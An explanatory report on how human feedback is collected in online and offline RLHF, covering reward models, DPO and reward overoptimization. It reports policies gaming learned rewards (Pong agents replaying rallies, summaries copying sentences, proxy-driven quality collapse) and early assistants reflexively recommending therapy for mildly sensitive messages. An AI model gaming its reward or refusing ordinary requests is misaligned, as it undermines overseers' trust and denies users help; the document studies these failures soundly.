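# Online and offline RLHF: how the feedback is collected, and what follows for theory and safety

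## What do "online" and "offline" mean in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its behaviour. It suits tasks where nobody can write the goal as a formula but most people can recognize a good result, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. With language models, people compare responses to the same prompt, and training then makes the kind they prefer more likely. RLHF, which ChatGPT made famous, is now one of several stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

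RLHF is offline when people give all their judgements before the model starts training on them. It is online when people keep judging the model's responses during training, so that their judgements affect what it learns next. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the theory, defines the terms the same way. Many other papers define them differently, so the same training procedure can be called "online" in one paper and "offline" in another.

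Early RLHF included collecting feedback during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. It describes RLHF as learning in which a person defines the objective and keeps refining it, and interactive, online feedback is one of its criteria for including work. Practice with language models moved away from this, and by the time of *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), it typically used a fixed batch of labelled pairs.

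### One prompt through the pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize posts from the forum site Reddit. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips on his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. The summary must be under 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The process starts with a supervised model, a language model that has learned to imitate summaries people wrote. This model is the starting point for the policy, the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. A frozen copy of the supervised model also serves as the reference policy, which the policy should stay close to.

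The next step is to collect preference labels. A rater reads the beach post and chooses between two summaries of it, both printed by Stiennon and colleagues. Summary A mentions a date at the beach with a girl the writer met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and do. Summary B mentions the first ever date, the cycling and the nerves. If the rater picks B, the label records only that they preferred B to A, not by how much. The rater here is a paid annotator, but could also be a user or an AI system.

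Most projects collect tens of thousands of such labels. For InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Even well-trained raters produce noisy labels, so any method that learns from the labels has to allow for disagreement. On a subset of the summary comparisons, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

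The usual way to allow for it is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

If B's reward exceeds A's by 1, raters should choose B in about 73% of comparisons. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change these percentages, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point so that the responses their labelers had written averaged zero.

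A reward model is a network, usually a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Training fits that number to the labels, using as the loss for each pair the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the rater's choice. For the beach post, where the rater chose B, the loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores B one point above A, and 1.31 if it scores A one point above B. The training step raises B's score relative to A's.

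In the last step the policy writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts probability towards the ones that scored well. The goal is the KL-regularized objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

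Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from the reference policy's. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Suppose a summary earns a reward of 1, and the policy has become 20 times as likely to write it as the reference policy was. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is about 0.3, which leaves 0.7. With $\beta = 0.5$ the penalty is about 1.5, which is more than the reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

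Both averages in the objective are over responses that the current policy generates. Training on such responses is on-policy sampling, whether a person or a model scores them. For example, Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts without human labels and used the reward model to score the responses.

### Three choices behind one word

"Online" can refer to whose responses the raters judge, when they judge them, or whether the raters are people. These choices are independent, and papers combine them in most of the possible ways.

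The responses in preference data can come from the reference policy, the current policy, an unrelated model, or people. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy directly to labelled pairs without a separate reward model. The pairs come from the reference policy in the formal description of the method, but Rafailov and colleagues note that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset, and the model that wrote its responses may not be available. Stiennon and colleagues sent raters a mixture of summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, the original Reddit authors and various baselines.

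When the pairs are collected matters because the policy changes during training. Pairs sampled from the reference policy are on-policy at the start, when the two models are identical, but become less representative of the policy's output as it changes. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that once the policy writes very differently from the original model, the reward model must score text unlike any it was trained on. Two ways to address this are a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the original model, and fresh labels, which are used to update the reward model on the policy's newer text.

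Online labels can come from a reward function instead of a human rater. In a small synthetic experiment, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) tests an "online" variant that discards its pairs at regular intervals and generates new ones from the current policy, with labels from a known reward function. Such an experiment can show how fresh labels affect an algorithm, but not what happens when raters are tired, inconsistent or persuadable.

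Four arrangements cover nearly everything in the literature.

| Arrangement | Responses that raters judge | When raters judge them | What the policy trains on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct offline training | The reference policy's, or those in an existing dataset | Before policy training | The labelled pairs themselves | DPO, from Rafailov and colleagues |
| Frozen-reward training | Usually the reference policy's | Before policy training | Its own new responses, scored by a reward model that no longer changes | The "offline" runs of Ziegler and colleagues |
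| Iterated RLHF | Those of the latest policy, often mixed with others | In rounds, between bouts of training | Its own new responses, scored by a reward model refitted each round | Reddit summaries, from Stiennon and colleagues |
| Online RLHF, updated after every batch | The current policy's | Throughout training | Its own new responses, scored by a reward model that changes with every batch | Batches of 64 prompts with a simulated rater, from Asghari and colleagues |

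Frozen-reward training is the easiest arrangement to misread because the policy generates so much new text during training. For tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, Ziegler and colleagues collected 5,000 comparisons of four continuations each, or at most 20,000 continuations in total. The policy then trained on two million continuations of its own, none of which people had seen when they gave the labels used to train the reward model.

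The example in the table's last row comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that defines offline, periodic and online RLHF in nearly these terms. In the offline version, the initial policy writes all the responses, a reward model trains on all the choices between them, and only then does the policy train. The periodic version, which is iterated RLHF, repeats this process. After every 400 batches of 64 prompts, the latest policy writes the next responses to be judged, and both models train again from their starting points on all the choices so far. In the online version, the reward model and policy each take a small step after every batch and never start over. With 200,000 training prompts and one choice per prompt, the offline version has one round of training, the periodic version has about eight, and the online version has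 some 3,000 small updates.

Their rater, though, is a larger reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It computes a Bradley-Terry probability for each pair and samples a choice from it. Strictly speaking, then, people made all their judgements before the experiment's training started. The experiment still belongs in the online row as a simulation, because the policy and its reward model learn only from a limited number of the simulator's choices between pairs, as they would with human raters. In frozen-reward training, by contrast, there is no limit on how many of the policy's responses can be scored.

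Real projects do not always fit in one row. InstructGPT is often used as the textbook case of frozen-reward training, but Ouyang and colleagues report that some of their comparisons came from policies already trained with PPO, so it involved a little iteration. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) is a fuller case of iterated RLHF, with many rounds in which labelers compared outputs of the current best policy. The online runs of Ziegler and colleagues fall between rounds and batches. Labels arrived during PPO training, with three quarters of the additional labels scheduled by the halfway point, and training paused whenever the labelers fell behind. After its first fit, the reward model was retrained afresh 19 times, at evenly spaced label counts, rather than updated continuously.

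### The same procedure under opposite names

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares "online" reinforcement-learning methods with "offline" methods such as DPO. Its online procedure fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to a fixed preference dataset, then optimizes the policy against that model using the policy's own samples. This is frozen-reward training, and apart from details of the update rule, it is the same procedure that Asghari and colleagues call offline RLHF.

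Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, use "online" as Song and colleagues do. They train policies with the same loss function and vary only the source of the responses, which is a fixed dataset for "offline" and the current policy for "online". In the online condition, a learned preference model picks the winner of each new pair. Tang and colleagues stress that this model learned from the same pairs that the offline condition uses. People therefore contributed the same information to both conditions.

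Stiennon and colleagues add to the confusion by describing an online method as offline. They write that they moved "entirely to the offline setting", meaning that they sent labelers large batches and retrained between them, whereas Ziegler and colleagues collected labels in a continuous stream. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers still judged summaries from recent policies, and the labels still shaped the next policy, so this is online RLHF in its coarse form by the definition given at the outset.

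In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner is online when it acts in its environment and receives a reward for what it did. PPO with a frozen reward model is online in this sense if the reward model counts as the environment. It is not online if the environment is the person whose preferences the model is supposed to learn, because the policy gets no feedback from that person during training. Tang and colleagues come close to this point when they note that ordinary online learning assumes access to the true reward, whereas RLHF has only an estimate from old labels.

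This report defines "online" and "offline" by how human feedback is collected, because the safety questions depend on whether people are still judging the model while it changes. Training is online only if it keeps receiving new labels on the current policy's responses. Frozen-reward training is therefore offline RLHF with on-policy sampling, whatever a paper calls it. This difference is easily lost when papers cite each other. Asghari and colleagues, who use "online" to mean fresh labels, cite Tang and colleagues for the advantage of online methods. They correctly attribute that advantage to on-policy sampling but don't mention that the human labels in that study never changed. A reader who applies Asghari and colleagues' definition to Tang and colleagues' result will wrongly attribute the gain to fresh feedback.

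## How is human feedback gathered in each setting?

In online RLHF, a team has to keep giving raters the model's latest responses and get the labels back before the model has changed too much. Offline RLHF has no such deadline, and a team that reuses published labels needs no raters of its own. Several of the best-documented projects compromised by collecting labels and retraining in rounds.

### Labelling while the model trains

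*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought human preferences to deep reinforcement learning, and it collected them online. It trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened.

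The contractors kept labelling new clips while the reward model and the agent trained. In the robotics tasks, they gave a quarter of the labels at the start, on clips from an untrained agent, and the rest at a gradually falling rate. This schedule gave the agent a usable reward early on and still left labels for the new situations it reached later. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and showed the contractors the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

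Each robotics task took 700 human labels and each game took 5,500. At three to five seconds per label, no experiment needed more than about five hours of human time, which cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing. The robotics agents performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the games, results ranged from beating an agent trained on the true reward to never getting past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function, using 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

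Christiano and colleagues tested whether labels had to keep arriving by running an ablation (an experiment that removes one component of a method) in which all the queries came at the beginning of training. Agents trained this way performed poorly. As the agent's behaviour changed, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the agent optimized that part. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they played the same rally over and over. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

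The labels in this ablation came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward, so careless raters did not cause the failure. These agents started out moving at random, and their early clips looked nothing like later play. But a language model can already write when RLHF begins, so labels on its early responses may stay useful for longer.

Ziegler and colleagues ran the comparison on a language model, with human labels in both conditions, and the result depended on the task. When the model continued stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, 5,000 labels worked about as well offline as online. Raters preferred the online version 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for description. For summaries, with 60,000 labels on each side, the online version won on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles in the main results, although the paper's introduction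 gives 71% for Reddit. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs often enough to measure how much the results varied by chance. The variation may have been large, since on Reddit posts their model with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000 in 60% of cases.

They also found online collection hard to run. Labelling, reward modelling and policy training all depended on one another, so a bug in any of them broke the whole system. To debug one part, they often had to switch temporarily to offline training. Sometimes workers also gave bad labels, and the reward model might already have trained on those labels by the time quality checks identified the worker.

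One bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The instructions told labelers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy learned to write only that, in fluent English. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it ended. They suggest giving every labeler a way to stop training, like the cord that workers can pull to stop a Toyota assembly line.

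### Working in rounds

Ziegler and colleagues eventually recommended iterated RLHF, with labels collected in batches. Stiennon and colleagues did this the following year, training each new reward model on every label collected so far. The total grew from about 11,000 labels for the first model to 42,000, 47,000 and finally 65,000.

The researchers had no systematic plan for which models to sample from. By the counts they list, fewer than a quarter of the final comparisons included a summary from a policy trained with PPO. The rest included only summaries from supervised models, the Reddit posters' own summaries, and summaries that a reward model had picked as the best of many supervised samples. Iterated RLHF can therefore use mostly labels for responses that the latest policy did not generate.

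*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected data for an early assistant in three phases. In the first, raters made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons between responses from an initial model. In the second, they made 52,000 comparisons between responses that a reward model had selected, usually as the best of 16. In the last, which took about five weeks, they made 22,000 comparisons between responses from RLHF policies that the team replaced roughly every week. After each update, the team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies, rather than continuing to train the existing ones.

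The aim was to collect examples of very good responses, because the reward model had been trained on few of them and was least reliable at high scores. The newest policy had been trained to score highly, so its responses were a likely source of more examples.

Bai and colleagues tested the benefit by training two policies on equally large datasets, with all other settings the same. One policy used the 44,000 comparisons from the first phase, and the other used about 15,000 from each phase. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The weekly updates may not fully explain this preference, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-16 selection without any RLHF policy. Bai and colleagues also point out that the crowdworkers probably got better during the project, so the later labels may also have been more accurate.

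In the weekly phase, people judged the changing model's responses only for helpfulness. The harmlessness data consisted of 44,000 older comparisons, nearly all of them on the initial model's responses.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta trained its chat models on over a million human comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. Later batches tended to be larger because Meta added annotators and the annotators got faster. As the models improved, annotators also found the choices harder and rated a much larger share of pairs as nearly equal. Bai and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Their final reward model predicted the raters' choice in 74% of first-phase comparisons but only 67% of those from the weekly phase. Later labels are more relevant to the current policy but more likely to record near ties.

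For Llama 3, Meta ran six rounds of training, each with new preference labels. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the reward model on all the labels available at the time but used only the latest batches for DPO. A likely reason is that old comparisons can still help train a reward model to predict what people like, whereas DPO trains the policy directly on the labelled responses, and old responses may no longer resemble the policy's output. DPO is usually an offline method, but Meta's use of it was iterated RLHF because every round included new labels.

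Researchers have also collected feedback in rounds for tasks other than text. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), people asked an agent to build towers, and others could label how well it did. After 55,000 initial episodes, the researchers ran two rounds, adding the new feedback to the old before retraining.

| Project | What raters compared | Human labels | When the labels arrived |
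|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Two short clips of an agent | 700 per robotics task, 5,500 per game | Throughout training |
| Ziegler and colleagues, online runs | Four continuations or summaries | 5,000 to 60,000 per task | Throughout training |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries | About 65,000 | In large batches between training runs |
| Bai and colleagues | Two replies in a conversation | About 118,000 for helpfulness, 44,000 for harmlessness | Last 22,000 in roughly weekly rounds |
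| *Llama 2* | Two model responses | Over 1 million | In 14 weekly batches |

### Prompts and responses

Prompts for summarization already exist as Reddit posts and news articles. An assistant has to respond to whatever people ask, so Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers write the prompts. Each crowdworker started a conversation on any topic, saw two replies at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from that reply. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. From the second turn on, the prompt included text written by a model, so replacing the model changed the prompts as well as the replies. A fixed dataset can't reproduce this effect.

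For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful reply. This let them explore how badly a conversation could go, but it left almost no examples of good replies in conversations that had turned harmful. Bai and colleagues think this is partly why many early policies answered any mildly sensitive message by recommending therapy or professional help. They advise others to have raters choose the better reply.

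The two responses may come from different models. RLHF tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so Bai and colleagues often had several versions of the policy answering at once. For Llama 3, Meta drew the two responses to each prompt from two different models, which could differ in their training data and methods. Some prompts also had a third response, an edited version that ranked above both. Such data is recent, but part of it comes from people or from models other than the policy being trained.

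Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four responses at a time to save reading time, since a labeler then had to read the prompt only once for all four. They had earlier tried ratings from 1 to 10, but labelers adjusted to the changing policy and their scores drifted, so an 8 from late in training might not have meant the same as an 8 from the start. With comparisons, a labeler only has to pick the best of the responses shown.

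### Checking the raters

Scale AI, which supplied labelers to Ziegler and colleagues, mixed test questions into the work. Several trusted labelers had agreed on the answers to these questions, and Scale removed freelancers who did badly on them. The test questions used text from the original model, so they started to look different from the real questions as training changed the policy, which made them a weaker check.

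The labelers also took a shortcut by favoring copied sentences, which are easy to check for accuracy. Their instructions did not tell them to penalize copying. As new labels kept rewarding it, the online policy learned to copy whole sentences, which made up 71% of its output on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues had wanted something better than copying, and they say online collection made it harder to notice what was going wrong.

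Their offline runs had the same weakness because the team had expected to need online collection and so used the fast labelling system for everything. The comparison between online and offline training therefore leaves out one of the main practical advantages of offline data, which is the time to check labels before training.

Stiennon and colleagues gave their labelers paid training and required them to reach a minimum speed and level of agreement with the researchers. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare people's answers. Most batches also repeated a comparison between the supervised model's summaries and those written by the Reddit posters. The labelers' preference between the two stayed roughly constant over time, which suggests that their standards did too.

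Even so, labelers' agreement with the researchers fell from about 85% on the easiest comparisons to 65% on the hardest, which were between two summaries from the same RL policy. Online RLHF relies most on comparisons like these. Taking the majority of three labels raised average agreement from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs. Removing low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate, and removing labelers who often disagreed with others did not help.

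Bai and colleagues found that ordinary checks on workers suited open conversations poorly. People who raised harder topics tended to get lower agreement scores, and the models changed so often that the comparisons were "a moving target". The team chose workers for the quality and variety of their writing, expecting good writers to be good judges. Their researchers later agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons. At one point, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data.

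Collecting and training on this feedback takes far more effort than comparing clips of Pong. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of labeler hours and much of their own time, and training their larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. Bai and colleagues talked to their regular workers every day and raised the pay per task when best-of-16 selection made the model slower to reply. Each further round adds labeling and retraining, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the iterated approach as effective but expensive and slow.

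### Published labels, AI raters and users

The cheapest option is to download existing preference labels. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) lists several public collections, including 20,000 comparisons of answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could search the web, and 385,000 preferences about answers to questions in 18 subject areas. According to the survey, such data is easy to get and often more varied than one policy's own responses. But the labels judge answers written by other models or by people, so a model trained on them gets no feedback on its own mistakes.

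Some teams choose fixed data knowingly. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) fine-tunes a model to reply to customers' online reviews. Its researchers considered feedback from live users too expensive, so they built preference pairs from past reviews and replies. They acknowledge that staying very close to this data could limit the model, since the old replies were not always good, so they loosen the constraint that keeps the policy near it.

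AI raters make labels cheaper still. In the RLAIF project, described in the 2024 survey, Google's PaLM 2 replaced people in labelling data from existing collections. Another public dataset contains about a million AI-generated preferences. An AI rater can also label a policy's new outputs after every update, which would be too expensive with human raters. But the training is still offline RLHF if it uses no new human judgements.

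Users can give labels without pay. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a website where visitors write their own prompts, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Between April 2023 and January 2024, the site received about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users. The votes are used to rank models rather than to train one, and they were spread over more than 50 models. In its later months the site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day. By comparison, Meta collected a million comparisons for the Llama 2 family of models over 14 weeks, or about 10,000 a day.

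A company with a popular product can collect much more feedback, because ordinary use produces it. A user might click a thumbs-up, react with an emoji, or accept a line of code that the model suggested. These signals come from real tasks and from the version of the model in use at the time. Learning from such signals is older than language models. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to research on search engines, some of which learned from clicks.

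These signals are also harder to interpret than a paid rater's choice. The user has usually seen only one response, so there is no comparison to put into the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer can instead train a model to predict the signal and use the prediction as a reward. But a programmer may accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, and people who click a rating may differ from those who don't. Training on user feedback is online only if the developer keeps collecting reactions to each updated model, because stored ratings are a fixed dataset.

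Outsiders often can't tell how far a model learned from people's judgements of its own recent responses, and this is true of Anthropic's models after Claude 2. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their training data, inferred from Bai and colleagues' paper how Anthropic had obtained its prompts, but found nothing on this in later work. Anthropic said it had added some human feedback in languages other than English for Claude 2, but not how much, and the survey found no figures on the scale of collection for the models that followed.

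## How is reward modelled, and why does the learned reward go wrong?

People can judge only a small fraction of what a policy writes, so every RLHF method has to generalize from their judgments to unlabelled responses. A team can fit an explicit reward model once and freeze it, or keep updating it as labels arrive. DPO instead derives the reward from the policy's own probabilities. All of these rewards are estimates, and with enough training the policy will exploit their errors.

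### What comparisons can teach

The arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward can differ between prompts, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy. This ambiguity therefore does no harm in training. But a response with a reward of 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with a reward of 1 on another.

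According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a more serious limit is that reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar responses, and more labels of the same kind may not fix this. If a model cannot represent the true reward exactly, training only fits it as closely as possible on the responses in its data. Similarly, a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve well but be far off further along, however many points are added from the first stretch. A reward model fitted once can therefore give wrong rewards after the policy changes, even with unlimited labels on the old policy's responses.

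### DPO's implicit reward

DPO starts from the KL-regularized objective, which has an exact solution. For a reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the results sum to one. To see why this is the best policy, take the logarithm, solve for $r$, and substitute it into the objective for one prompt:

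$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi=\pi_r$.

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean adding up every possible response, which is hopeless for text. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by writing the reward in terms of its optimal policy:

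$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards, and the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on that difference.

For example, suppose the reference policy writes summary A of the beach post 80% of the time and summary B 20% of the time. A's reward is 0, B's is 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The weights are 0.8 for A and $0.2\times e^2\approx1.48$ for B, so $Z$ is about 2.28, and the best policy writes A 35% of the time and B 65%. Calculating the rewards back from these probabilities gives $0.5\log(0.35/0.8)\approx-0.41$ for A and $0.5\log(0.65/0.2)\approx0.59$ for B. Both are 0.41 below the original rewards, so the gap between them is still 1.

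DPO can therefore put the policy it is training, $\pi_\theta$, straight into the reward model's loss. Let $\rho_\theta(y)$ be the ratio of a response's probability under this policy to its probability under the reference policy. With $y_w$ for the response the rater chose, $y_l$ for the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_w)-\beta\log\rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

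The quantity $\beta\log\rho_\theta(y)$ is the implicit reward. It starts at zero for every response because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. Each training step then raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly. A pair has a weight of 0.73 if the rejected response's implicit reward is one point higher than the chosen one's, and 0.27 if it is one point lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make the model's text degenerate.

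They also prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent in this form. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that the match between rewards and policies holds when the policy can set the probability of each response separately. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some rewards, and DPO must approximate the rest, just as an explicit reward model must.

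*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward consistently generalized less well than an explicit reward model in tests with models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The reason was unclear, since both can use the same network, data and loss. But an explicit model computes the reward from the network's internal representation of the whole response, while an implicit one computes it from the probabilities of the individual words.

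Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to this difference. Raising the implicit reward of one response may not raise the reward of another that makes the same point in other words, and may even lower it. They trained both kinds of reward model from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models did better when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects for both.

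Razin and colleagues also tested the explanation that an implicit model does worse because it has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, even though it could not write any valid routes.

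### Training past the peak

Overoptimization is further training that raises the learned reward while true quality falls. Measuring it with human raters would take a very large number of labels, because they would have to judge responses from every stage of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treats the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimized against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

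They optimized with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34.

Single prompts are erratic, but the average over many prompts follows a smooth curve. The gold score rises, peaks and falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted are

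$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method (this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty's weight), and the initial policy scores zero. Before running best-of-n with more than 1,000 samples, the researchers accurately predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000 samples from its curve.

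The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n that is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and its height is $\beta$ times that distance. Taking $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$ purely for illustration gives:

| KL divergence | Its square root, $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
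| 20 (the peak) | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

At a KL divergence of 148, the policy scores no better than it did at the start. Whatever the two constants are, the gain on this curve disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Small changes in $\beta$ move the peak a long way. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106.

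In the experiments, larger proxies had a lower $\beta$, so the policy could safely move further. More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons, because below that the proxies were barely better than chance. Training on the same labels four times gave no benefit, while using four times as many different labels helped considerably. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

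Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Noise explains part of the gap between proxy and gold scores. If a proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise with the same variance, then choosing responses with high proxy scores raises the true reward half as much as the proxy score, but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the labelled data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

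### The same curve without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a slight late decline in their results was overoptimization. A year later, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with seven strengths of KL constraint, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

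With all three methods, performance rose and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With a loose constraint, models often did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse as they moved further from the reference policy. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two implicit rewards rather than an ever larger one, was the least affected. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in the square root of the divergence did about equally well. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization.

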